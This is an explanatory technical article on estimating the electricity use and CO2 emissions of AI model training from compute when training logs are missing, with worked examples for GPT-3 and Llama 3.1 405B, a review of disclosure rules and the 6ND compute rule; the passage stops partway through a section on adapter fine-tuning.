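# Estimating the Carbon Emissions of AI Training from Compute When Training Logs Are Missing

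## What does a training emissions estimate measure, and what is missing without logs?

Training an AI model means running calculations on specialised chips, often thousands of them, for days or weeks. The chips need electricity, and many of the power stations that supply it release greenhouse gases. A training emissions estimate gives the amount of those gases, usually in tonnes of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), a unit that converts methane, nitrous oxide and other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained in 2020, emitted 552 tonnes, roughly what a passenger jet emits in three round trips between San Francisco and New York.

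A training emissions estimate covers the electricity used for training. It excludes the manufacture of the chips, the water that data centres consume, and all later use of the model. The excluded parts can be large. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by the chipmaker Nvidia that 80–90% of machine-learning work is inference, or running finished models. Their follow-up paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), separates operational emissions, which come from running the equipment, from lifecycle emissions, which also include the carbon from making everything from the chips to the buildings. Training estimates normally count only operational emissions.

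### Units and terms

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, in watts, and energy is power multiplied by time. A 500-watt device that runs for two hours uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh.

Computing work also has a total and a rate, and their names are easy to confuse. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Training GPT-3 needed about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

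An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Each V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s but averaged 24.6 trillion during the run. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into operations the model needs, was therefore about 20%.

Thermal design power (TDP) is the manufacturer's power rating for a chip at its maximum theoretical load, which is 300 watts for the V100. Outsiders often use it because they have no measurement. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023), in *Counting Carbon*, call it a fair approximation for many chips but note that chips do not run at full load throughout training. OpenAI measured 330 watts per accelerator for GPT-3, which is above the TDP because it includes each chip's share of the power used by memory, fans, network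 links and host processors.

A data centre also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in power conversion. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The industry average in 2020 was 1.58, meaning overhead added 58% to the electricity used for computing, while large cloud companies had a PUE of about 1.10.

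The last quantity is grid carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity. The US average in 2020 was 0.429 kilograms per kWh (the number is the same in tonnes per MWh). *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses a world average of 0.445 for models with no known training site. Individual sites can be far cleaner; the figure for a Google data centre in Oklahoma was 0.088.

### The calculation that logs allow

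If the operator metered the electricity for a run, one multiplication is enough:

emissions = metered electricity × carbon intensity

BLOOM, an open language model about the size of GPT-3, is a rare case in which researchers had internal energy logs. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reprints the figures, which are 433 MWh of energy and 24.7 tonnes of emissions on a grid at 0.057 tonnes per MWh. Even with logs, readers need to know what the meter covered. The 433 MWh exclude the data centre's overhead, and applying a PUE of 1.2 raises the total to about 30 tonnes. If the meter had covered the whole building, its reading would already have included cooling, and multiplying by PUE would count it twice.

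Without a meter reading, the next best method rebuilds the electricity from running time:

emissions = accelerator-hours × power per accelerator × PUE × carbon intensity

Accelerator-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. For example, a hypothetical laboratory that trains a model on 64 accelerators for ten days uses 64 × 240 = 15,360 accelerator-hours. If each accelerator, with its share of the server around it, draws 500 watts on average, the computing equipment uses 7,680 kWh. A PUE of 1.2 brings the total to 9,216 kWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, the run emits about 3.7 tonnes. The same run on a grid that emits 0.05 kg per kWh would emit less than half a tonne.

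The much-quoted GPT-3 figure comes from this second method. Ten thousand chips running for 14.8 days make 3.55 million accelerator-hours. At 330 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.10, that gives 1,289 MWh, which matches the published 1,287 MWh apart from rounding. OpenAI supplied the measured power, the total FLOP and the PUE, but Patterson and colleagues assumed the US average for carbon intensity.

### What a log would hold, and how seldom anyone publishes it

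Mozafari (2026), in *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*, proposes a minimum record for research papers. Each paper would report the accelerator model and number of chips, along with the measured kWh or, if no measurement is available, an estimate from power, utilisation and running time. It would give the PUE from the data centre's operator where possible, and otherwise an assumed value and its source. It would also state the grid region, the date or period, and whether the carbon intensity was an hourly value or an annual average. Finally, it would describe the workload, using details such as FLOP, running time and the amount of data. Mozafari finds that most AI papers still report only GPU-hours, FLOP or model size.

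Wang and colleagues tallied what developers disclose on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. They searched the model descriptions, configuration files and any referenced technical reports for the 5,227 distinct models with more than 5,000 downloads as of August 2025.

| Item | Models disclosing it | Share of 5,227 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU type | 955 | 18.25% |
| Number of devices | 414 | 7.91% |
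| Training emissions | 292 | 5.58% |
| Running time | 179 | 3.42% |
| Training region | 54 | 1.03% |
| Electricity used | 15 | 0.29% |
| Grid carbon intensity | 5 | 0.10% |

These are popular models, and emissions reporting is rarer on the rest of Hugging Face. Of about 2.1 million repositories, 2,422 have an entry in the site's emissions field, and another 126 mention energy or emissions in their descriptions. Together, they make up less than 0.2% of the total.

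The accelerator-hours method needs the chip type, the number of chips, the running time, and either a region or a carbon intensity. The region or carbon intensity is the scarcest of these. At most 59 of the 5,227 models could have either on record, so an outsider could complete the calculation from published facts for at most about 1% of the models, and probably fewer.

It is also odd that nearly twenty times as many models disclose emissions as disclose electricity use. Readers cannot check an emissions total published without its calculation, and some totals are clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues initially found 338 models with a disclosed total and excluded 46. One was a text-moderation model with reported emissions of 0.04 grams, equivalent to running a single GPU for about one second. Another was a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model listed at 5,380 tonnes, nearly ten times GPT-3's emissions,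 though it used about a hundredth of the compute. The model's repository no longer lists that figure. The FLOP count exposed the Nvidia error, so knowing the compute helps even when a developer has published an emissions figure.

Asking developers directly also leaves most of the information missing. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia sampled 500 machine-learning papers from 2012 to 2021 and wrote to each paper's first author to ask where the model trained, on what hardware and for how long. They got usable information for 77 papers, a response rate of 15.4%.

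Outsiders can often work out the amount of computation used in training, because it depends largely on the size of the model and of its training data. Estimates made without logs therefore start from this amount, measured in FLOP, and convert it to electricity and then to emissions, using typical values for anything the developer did not report.

### The first outside estimates

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia credit Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) with the first paper of this kind, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. The three researchers trained several language models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and sampled the power draw of the GPUs and CPUs. They then multiplied average power by the training times that the models' developers had reported, by a PUE of 1.58 and by the US average carbon intensity, 0.954 pounds per kWh. They estimated that training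 the larger version of the Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend, used 201 kWh and emitted 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2e.

Another line in the same table, for neural architecture search, became famous. Neural architecture search is an automated procedure that tries many model designs to find a better one. Google researchers had used it to find an improved Transformer, and Strubell and colleagues estimated the search's emissions at 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. Newspapers later presented this number as the emissions from training a single model, although a search serves a whole class of problems and developers do not repeat it for every model.

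The estimate itself was also 88 times too high. The Google researchers had reported that their search ran for 979 million training steps, and the large Transformer took 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight GPUs. Dividing 979 million by 300,000 gives about 3,263 complete trainings, and at 84 hours each that makes 274,120 hours, exactly the figure in the 2019 table. The calculation therefore assumed that every step of the search took as long as a step on the full-size model. In fact, the search used a small proxy task, and only the successful designs were scaled up afterwards. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, had access to the real run, which used 200 TPUs for 6.8 days, consumed 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes. By their account, the misunderstanding about the proxy task would have made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation, and the remaining factor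 of almost five reflects the efficiency of Google's own equipment and data centre.

Strubell and colleagues' table has a second entry for the search, 32,623 hours on a TPU, the type of chip Google used. This is close to the real run's 32,640 chip-hours. They left the energy and emissions columns blank for that entry because no public information existed on how much power a TPU drew. Google later gave the TPU's average power during this run as 208 watts. With that figure and their own values for PUE and carbon intensity, Strubell and colleagues would have estimated emissions of about 4.6 tonnes.

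Outside estimates can also come out too low. For a single training run of the large Transformer, the 2021 paper gives 316 kWh, over 50% more than the 201 kWh estimated in 2019 for the same kind and number of GPUs running for the same three and a half days. Almost all of the difference comes from the power per chip, which is 296 watts with the rest of the server included, against about 189 in the earlier estimate. Patterson and colleagues' 2022 claim that faulty estimates and extrapolations ran 100 to 100,000 times too high concerns a few widely repeated cases, which the researchers had an interest in correcting. They sensibly want developers to publish energy and emissions themselves, since only developers hold the records.

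### Who asks for the figures now

Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep. The adopted text, as reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), includes the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If a provider does not know the consumption, the figure "may be based on information about computational resources used". Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guidance page from the German network regulator, describes the duty in the same terms. A provider without electricity records may therefore estimate its own model's energy use from compute, roughly as outsiders do.

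The duty will give the public little usable information. It concerns energy, not emissions, so the wording on energy does not require a grid region or a carbon intensity. The EU's AI Office can demand the documentation, according to the Green Software Foundation, which promotes low-carbon software, but that does not make it public. The phrase "energy consumption of the model" also leaves unclear whether training alone counts. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) takes it to cover both training and operation.

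The European Commission is still working out how to measure AI's energy use and emissions. It held a consultation from April to May 2026 as part of a study of energy use across a model's whole life. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* lists two intended results: a measurement framework for the AI Act's energy aims and a possible energy and emissions label for AI.

California's SB 253 requires emissions reports for whole companies rather than for individual models. It applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the three categories of emissions: Scope 1 comes from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys, and Scope 3 from other indirect sources,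 including suppliers. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026. According to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026), the rule covers about 2,500 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had published a carbon report before.

These reports give one total for a whole company. Eric Masanet, who studies data-centre energy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that most or all technology companies' environmental reports don't list AI separately, let alone one training run. Training emissions are even harder to identify when a developer rents another company's data centre. The developer is then buying computing rather than electricity, so the emissions would probably count under its Scope 3.

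Scope 3 reporting was to begin in 2027, but on 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this part of the state law probably violates the First Amendment. One reason was that companies would have to collect data from suppliers or use industry averages and proxy data, and the court found neither accurate enough to justify compelling companies to report. European law, by contrast, accepts an estimate based on computational resources when nothing better is available.

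The ruling is preliminary. A trial court must now decide whether the Scope 3 rules can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it finds they cannot, Morrison Foerster expects California will probably be unable to enforce any of the law, including Scope 1 and 2 reporting, which has just begun.

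## How does the formula turn computation into tonnes of CO2?

An estimate from compute is the accelerator-hours method with one input replaced. Instead of reading the running time from a log, the estimator works it out from the amount of computation and the speed of the chips. The whole calculation fits on one line:

E = F × P / (θ × u) × A × s × PUE × I

E is the emissions from training and F is the training compute in FLOP. P is the average power of one accelerator, θ (theta) is its peak speed and u is its utilisation. Two factors are new. The runtime amplification factor, A, is the actual running time divided by the time calculated from F, θ and u, so a run that lost no time to crashes or restarts has an A of 1. Server overhead, s, is the power of all the computing equipment divided by the power of the accelerators alone. PUE and the grid's carbon intensity, I, are used as in the accelerator-hours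 method.

### Step by step, with GPT-3

The formula first converts operations into time. A chip's actual speed is its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation, and for GPT-3's V100s this was 24.6 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one V100 would need 12.8 billion seconds, or about 405 years, to perform the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3's training. Patterson and colleagues also give 405 years for the run.

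The second step turns time into energy. A watt is one joule per second, so watts multiplied by seconds gives joules. A megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules. The remaining steps scale the energy up to include what everything around the chips uses, then convert it to emissions.

| Step | Unit of the result | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start with F | FLOP | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Divide by θ × u (24.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s) | accelerator-seconds | 1.28 × 10¹⁰ |
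| Multiply by A (1) | accelerator-seconds | 1.28 × 10¹⁰ |
| Multiply by P (330 W) | joules | 4.21 × 10¹² |
| Multiply by s (1) | joules | 4.21 × 10¹² |
| Multiply by PUE (1.10) | joules | 4.63 × 10¹² |
| Divide by 3.6 × 10⁹ | MWh | 1,287 |
| Multiply by I (0.429 t per MWh) | tonnes of CO2e | 552 |

Utilisation, A, s and PUE are ratios and have no units.

The result matches the published 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes, but this only confirms the algebra, because any two of compute, average speed and total chip time determine the third. A real test requires a running time recorded separately.

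Server overhead, s, is 1 in this example because OpenAI's figure of 330 watts already includes each chip's share of the server. Patterson and colleagues define power per processor this way throughout. A TDP covers only the chip, so an estimator who starts from it needs an s above 1. Using an s above 1 with a figure that already includes the server would count the overhead twice.

A similar rule applies to speed. A chip's peak speed depends on the number precision, so a utilisation figure is meaningful only alongside the peak its author assumed. Utilisation and peak speed affect the estimate only through their product, which is the speed the chip reaches.

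### Why the number of chips drops out

The formula does not contain the number of accelerators. This is convenient, since few developers disclose it. Putting the number back in, as N, shows why it is unnecessary:

running time = F × A / (N × θ × u)

power of all accelerators = N × P

energy = running time × power = F × A × P / (θ × u)

Doubling the number of chips halves the running time and doubles the power, so the energy stays the same. In theory, OpenAI could have used the same electricity to train GPT-3 on 5,000 V100s in a month instead of on 10,000 in two weeks.

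N can still affect the estimate through utilisation. Chips that train a model together must exchange results, and large groups often spend more of their time waiting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports training a model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384 because each group of GPUs had a smaller batch of data to work on. If power per chip stays the same, that drop raises the electricity used per FLOP by about 5%.

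The effect can be much larger. *LLMCarbon* (Faiz, Kaneda et al., 2023) cites a utilisation of 47% for a model of GPT-3's size on about 1,500 well-configured V100s, compared with 19.7% on the 10,000 that OpenAI used. At 47% and the same 330 watts per chip, GPT-3 would have needed about 540 MWh instead of 1,287. An estimator can therefore ignore the number of chips only if the utilisation figure suits the size of the run.

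### When utilisation drops out as well

Wang and colleagues print a version of the formula, their Equation 4, in which utilisation cancels along with the number of chips. They apply it once to power and once to time:

power = N × P × u × PUE

running time = F × A / (N × θ × u)

The product is F × P / θ × A × PUE, and multiplying it by I gives the emissions. Utilisation cancels out, and the equation has no term for server overhead. Utilisation also cancels out of the equations printed in *LLMCarbon*.

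A chip's power draw falls somewhat as utilisation falls, but not in proportion, because a chip that is waiting for data or moving numbers in and out of memory still uses electricity. Multiplying rated power by utilisation wrongly assumes that a chip at 40% utilisation draws 40% of its rated power and that an idle chip draws none.

The assumption that power draw falls in proportion to speed can be far off, as it is for GPT-3. Its V100s ran at about 20% of peak speed, so under this assumption each should have drawn about 59 of its rated 300 watts. OpenAI measured 330 watts per GPU, including its share of the server's power, and no plausible server share could account for the 271-watt difference. With the V100's rating, Equation 4 gives 230 MWh and 99 tonnes of CO2 for the whole run, less than a fifth of the published figures.

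The cancellation also means that raising utilisation through better engineering doesn't lower the estimate. If a developer doubles utilisation from 20% to 40%, the run takes half as long, but Equation 4 gives the same emissions.

The first of two possible defences of the equation depends on θ being sustained throughput, the speed a chip keeps up in practice, which is how Wang and colleagues describe it. P / θ would then be the correct energy per operation, and the equation would not need a separate utilisation factor. However, their example value for Nvidia's A100 GPU is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which their appendix lists as the chip's peak.

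Second, A could make up the difference, since they describe it as covering communication overhead and inefficiencies from splitting work across chips. For an A100 at 35% utilisation, A would have to be about 2.9, even without allowing for crashes or restarts. Using that A in a formula that also includes utilisation would count the same delays twice.

The appendix to the same paper does the calculation correctly. It works out running time from peak speed and utilisation, then multiplies by an average power for each type of chip without reducing it for utilisation. For an A100, Wang and colleagues assume 400 watts and a utilisation of 0.35. The two versions then give different amounts of energy per operation, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

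- Equation 4: 400 / (3.12 × 10¹⁴) = 1.3 picojoules per FLOP
- Appendix: 400 / (3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) = 3.7 picojoules per FLOP

The appendix assumes utilisations of 0.20 to 0.45, depending on the chip. Equation 4 therefore understates accelerator energy by a factor of 2.2 to 5.

The error can also change which chip looks more efficient, because the factor varies. The T4, a small Nvidia GPU, has an assumed power of 70 watts, a peak of 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and a utilisation of 0.20. Equation 4 gives an energy use of 1.1 picojoules per FLOP, slightly less than for the A100. Including utilisation raises the T4's figure to 5.4 picojoules per FLOP, nearly 50% more than the A100's, also adjusted for utilisation.

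### A full example: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta has published its compute, its GPU-hours and an emissions figure. The Llama Team put the compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 120 times GPT-3's. The model trained on up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, eight to a server. For the H100, Wang and colleagues assume a power of 600 watts, a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a utilisation of 0.45.

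1. **Time.** The chips' assumed speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.45, or 4.45 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing the compute by this speed gives 8.54 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 23.7 million GPU-hours. With no allowance for lost time, A is 1.
2. **Accelerator energy.** At 600 watts each, the GPUs use about 14,200 MWh.
3. **Servers.** The paper's appendix adds 20% of the GPUs' power for processors, memory and network cards, plus 350 watts per server for fixed loads and networking. Eight H100s draw 4,800 watts and the additions come to 1,310, so s is 6,110 / 4,800, or about 1.27. The total rises to about 18,100 MWh.
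4. **Data centre.** The appendix uses a PUE of 1.2 for every model, which brings the total to about 21,700 MWh.
5. **Emissions.** At 0.41 tonnes per MWh, the run emits about 8,900 tonnes.

Meta's model card for the Llama 3.1 family, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 8,930 tonnes for the 405B model. This figure is location-based, meaning it reflects the local grid's electricity mix. Meta also lists a market-based figure of zero because it buys enough renewable energy to match its electricity use.

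Equation 4 gives only about 3,150 tonnes with the same inputs, or about 4,000 with server overhead added. Wang and colleagues published an estimate of 8,176 tonnes for this model, so they almost certainly used the appendix's method. Multiplying the 21,700 MWh above by a carbon intensity of 0.376 instead of 0.41 would give their figure.

### Why the match is partly luck

A gap of less than half a percent looks like strong support for the method. The individual inputs agree much less well.

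| Factor | Estimate from compute | Meta's figures | Estimate ÷ Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 23.7 million | 30.84 million | 0.77 |
| Power per GPU | 600 W | 700 W | 0.86 |
| Servers and data centre (s × PUE) | 1.52 | none visible | 1.52 |
| Tonnes per MWh | 0.41 | 0.414 | 0.99 |
| **Emissions** | **8,900 t** | **8,930 t** | **1.00** |

The estimate uses too few GPU-hours and less power per GPU, which together would put it about a third below Meta's figure. But it also adds 52% for servers and cooling, which Meta's figure does not appear to include, so the two totals are almost the same.

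The card doesn't list a carbon intensity. The 0.41 in the example is rounded from the value that Meta's own figures imply, so the agreement on intensity is not independent evidence. At the world average of 0.445, the estimate would be about 9,700 tonnes.

The card's numbers also show that the disclosed emissions are a calculation and not a meter reading. Meta lists GPU-hours and emissions for three sizes of Llama 3.1 and a power of 700 watts for each, which is the H100's TDP. Dividing emissions by GPU-hours and power gives nearly the same result each time:

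| Model | GPU-hours | Energy at 700 W | Disclosed emissions | Tonnes per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.46 million | 1,022 MWh | 420 t | 0.411 |
| 70B | 7.0 million | 4,900 MWh | 2,040 t | 0.416 |
| 405B | 30.84 million | 21,588 MWh | 8,930 t | 0.414 |

The small differences are within rounding. Meta evidently multiplied the GPU-hours by the chip's rated power and then by a single constant.

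It is unclear what that constant includes. Meta describes the power column as peak power per GPU "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but 700 watts is the unadjusted rating, so Meta may have applied a PUE at a later step. If the PUE were 1.1, the constant of 0.414 would correspond to a grid at 0.376 tonnes per MWh. In the table of factors, that factor of 1.1 would move from the last input row to the one above it without changing the total.

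The card cites Patterson and colleagues' 2022 paper for its method, but that paper is about Google. In *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a Hugging Face user, mrchrisadams, asked Meta whether the link was correct, then found more detail in the paper on the previous generation, Llama 2. For Llama 2, Meta used TDP in place of actual power and left out network links, the rest of the server and cooling. The constant 700 watts suggests that Meta again left out the rest of the server for Llama 3.1, although the Patterson paper counts all server components.

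The GPU-hours are the most useful number on the card because Meta could count them directly. The estimate is 23% below Meta's count, and differences in utilisation and productive time explain most of the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a utilisation of 38–43%, rather than the 45% used in the estimate, and productive training for a little over 90% of elapsed time. Using a utilisation of 41% and an A of 1.11 would raise the estimate to 28.9 million GPU-hours, within about 6% of Meta's count.

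These better inputs move the emissions estimate further from Meta's. With everything else unchanged, it rises from 8,900 to about 10,800 tonnes, 21% above the disclosed figure. Using Meta's own GPU-hours with the same power and overheads gives about 11,600 tonnes, and also raising the power to 700 watts gives about 13,400.

None of these estimates is necessarily closer to the truth than 8,930 tonnes. The GPUs may have averaged well below 700 watts, and Meta's servers and data centres may need less extra power than the appendix assumes. Only metered electricity use could show which estimate is closest. The example supports the general size of the estimate, since every version that accounts for utilisation gives between about 8,000 and 13,500 tonnes, but it does not show that the method is accurate to within a few percent.

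### Emissions per unit of compute

Dividing the formula by F leaves the emissions caused by each operation. Wang and colleagues call this AI training carbon intensity, or ATCI:

ATCI = E / F = P / (θ × u) × A × s × PUE × I

Their own definition follows Equation 4, so it includes neither u nor s. In either form, ATCI measures emissions per unit of compute, just as grid carbon intensity measures emissions per unit of electricity. An estimator who knows the ATCI of a typical run needs only a new run's compute to estimate its emissions.

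ATCI measures emissions per unit of compute, so it can fall while total emissions grow. GPT-3 emitted 1.76 tonnes per 10²¹ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B emitted 0.235 tonnes by Meta's figures, about 7.5 times less, although this overstates the difference because only GPT-3's figure includes the servers. Llama 3.1 405B still emitted about 16 times as much in total, because it needed about 120 times as much compute.

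Wang and colleagues report an average ATCI of 0.14 for models trained from scratch, including foundation models, and 0.23 for fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training. They give the unit as tonnes per EFLOP (10¹⁸ FLOP), but the numbers cannot be right in that unit.

At 0.14 tonnes per 10¹⁸ FLOP, training Llama 3.1 405B would have emitted 5.3 million tonnes of CO2. That is about 600 times Meta's figure and nearly 90 times the 60,000 tonnes that Wang and colleagues estimate for all 5,227 models in their study. At 0.14 tonnes per 10²¹ FLOP, it would have emitted about 5,300 tonnes, which is lower than Meta's figure but of the same order of magnitude.

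The study's totals support the same conclusion. The foundation and individual models together account for about 56,000 tonnes, and dividing by the average of 0.14 tonnes per unit gives 400,000 units of compute. If each unit were 10¹⁸ FLOP, the models would have used 4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, little more than GPT-3 alone and about a hundredth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. With units of 10²¹ FLOP, the total is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about ten times what Llama 3.1 405B used. An average over models need not equal total emissions divided by total compute, but that could hardly explain a shortfall as large as the one with the smaller unit. The values make sense only as tonnes per zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP).

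Even with the corrected unit, an average of 0.14 looks low. The two versions of the formula give the following values for the paper's two main Nvidia chips, at the world average carbon intensity, a PUE of 1.2 and an A of 1:

| Chip | Utilisation kept, servers included | Equation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.71 t per 10²¹ FLOP | 0.19 t per 10²¹ FLOP |
| H100 | 0.25 t per 10²¹ FLOP | 0.09 t per 10²¹ FLOP |

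The reported average falls between the two Equation 4 values and below both of the others. Cleaner grids could lower the average, but reaching 0.14 would require a grid at about 0.245 tonnes per MWh for H100s and about 0.09 for A100s. Most of the emissions estimated in the study come from the United States and China, where average grids are dirtier than either figure. Wang and colleagues may therefore have used Equation 4 to calculate their ATCI averages, even though their estimate for Llama 3.1 405B must have come from the appendix. If so, multiplying a model's compute by 0.14 will usually underestimate its emissions.

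The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' explanation of the differences between groups of models. Vision and multimodal models, which handle images as well as or instead of text, have an average ATCI of 0.16, against 0.13 for language models. The researchers attribute this partly to lower utilisation in vision training. But Equation 4 has no term for utilisation, and the appendix assigns the same utilisation to every model trained on a given type of chip, so the effect could appear only in models with disclosed running times, electricity or emissions. For the rest, a gap in ATCI mostly reflects which chips and grids the researchers assigned to each group.

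## How is training compute worked out when it is not reported?

For most language models, an outsider can estimate training compute from two numbers: the model's parameters and the tokens it processed in training. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The rule is:

F ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Researchers use the 6ND rule to estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). Wang and colleagues trace the rule to a 2020 OpenAI study of how language models improve with size and data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the published 3.14 × 10²³.

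### Where the six comes from

When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number from the layer before and adds the result to a running total. This forward pass therefore takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

Training then compares the model's prediction with the correct answer and works backwards through the layers. At each layer, the backward pass does two calculations, each as large as the forward one. One passes the error signal to the previous layer, and the other works out how much each parameter should change. Together they take 4 FLOP per parameter, and adding the forward pass brings the total to 6. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for predicting how models scale, also counts 2 FLOP for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass.

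Wang and colleagues report that the factor is usually between 5 and 8, and they use 6 for most language models. Using 5 instead would lower an estimate by 17%, and using 8 would raise it by 33%. These differences are small compared with the errors from a wrong token count.

### What the rule leaves out

The main omission is attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the other tokens in its input. These comparisons multiply tokens' values by one another and use no parameters, so a rule based on parameters misses them. They add roughly this much for every training token:

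extra FLOP per token ≈ 12 × layers × width × input length

Width is the number of values the model keeps for each token. *ScAn-Bench* and the technical report on Apertus, a pair of open language models from Switzerland, both use the formula for the attention part of their counts. In the Apertus report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) add up the operations one by one and publish the code. For the 70-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens, they get 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

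The 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% less, because it leaves out attention. The model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and it trained mainly on inputs of 4,096 tokens, so attention adds about 32 billion FLOP per token to the rule's 420 billion. This total may be slightly too high, because the published code compares every token with every other token in the input. A language model needs only the earlier tokens, so efficient software can skip about half of this work.

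The attention compute that 6ND leaves out grows with input length. Apertus can handle inputs of 65,536 tokens. At that length, attention would take about 515 billion FLOP per token, and training entirely on such inputs would take over twice the 6ND estimate. Apertus reached that length only in a separate phase after the main run.

Language models have large tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, and researchers disagree about whether to count them as parameters. The choice matters more in small models. Utpala, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models*, calculate the training compute of a 170-million-parameter model both ways. Processing one 1,024-token sequence takes 1,112 billion FLOP with the tables and 638 billion without them. The 6ND rule, applied to all the parameters, gives 1,042 billion. In Apertus 70B, the tables hold only about 3% of the parameters,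 so the choice barely affects the result.

The rule also leaves out recomputation. To save memory, many developers discard the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations, and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 to 8.

An emissions estimate should normally keep the factor at 6, because recomputation already appears as lower utilisation. Raising F as well would count recomputation twice.

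### Models that use only some of their parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of parallel blocks called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them to process each token. N in the 6ND rule should therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a single token.

DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

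6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, making both the compute and emissions estimates 18 times too high. DeepSeek-V3 would then appear to have needed over one and a half times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, when it needed less than a tenth as much.

If a developer doesn't state the active parameters, an outsider can often work them out from the model's configuration file. The active total is the number of parameters that every token uses plus the product of the number of experts chosen per layer, the number of expert layers and the size of one expert.

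Wang and colleagues then multiply the compute of every mixture-of-experts model by 1.5. They cite several measurements of how much routing and moving data between chips slow these models down. In one, chips reached 160 trillion FLOP/s on an ordinary model and 115 trillion on a mixture-of-experts model, a slowdown of 1.39 times. In another, utilisation fell from 32.5% to 27.9%, a slowdown of 1.16 times.

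The losses are real, but they are losses of time, so they belong in utilisation or in the runtime factor. A. Wang and colleagues may have put the correction in F because utilisation cancels out of their Equation 4. Anyone who uses their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3-like models and also assumes a low utilisation would count the slowdown twice.

The usual relation between parameters and compute does not hold for encoder-decoder models, such as Google's T5, in which one half reads the input and the other writes the output. Wang and colleagues give these models a factor of 7, but each token passes through only about half of the parameters, so a factor near 3 fits better if the token count covers both input and output.

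The 6ND estimate is too low for looped models because they run the same layers several times. Utpala and colleagues repeat two of a model's twelve layers an average of 6.5 times during training. The parameter count stays the same, but each training step takes 1.53 times as much compute, so 6ND would leave out about a third of it.

### Fine-tuning

If a developer fine-tunes all of a model's parameters, the factor is still 6. Only the fine-tuning tokens count, because the compute for the original training is attributed to the original model.

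Many developers instead freeze the existing parameters and train a small number of added ones, known as adapters. LoRA is the best-known method of this kind. Wang and colleagues count each frozen parameter as a fraction of a trainable one:

F ≈ 6 × (α × frozen parameters + trainable parameters) × tokens

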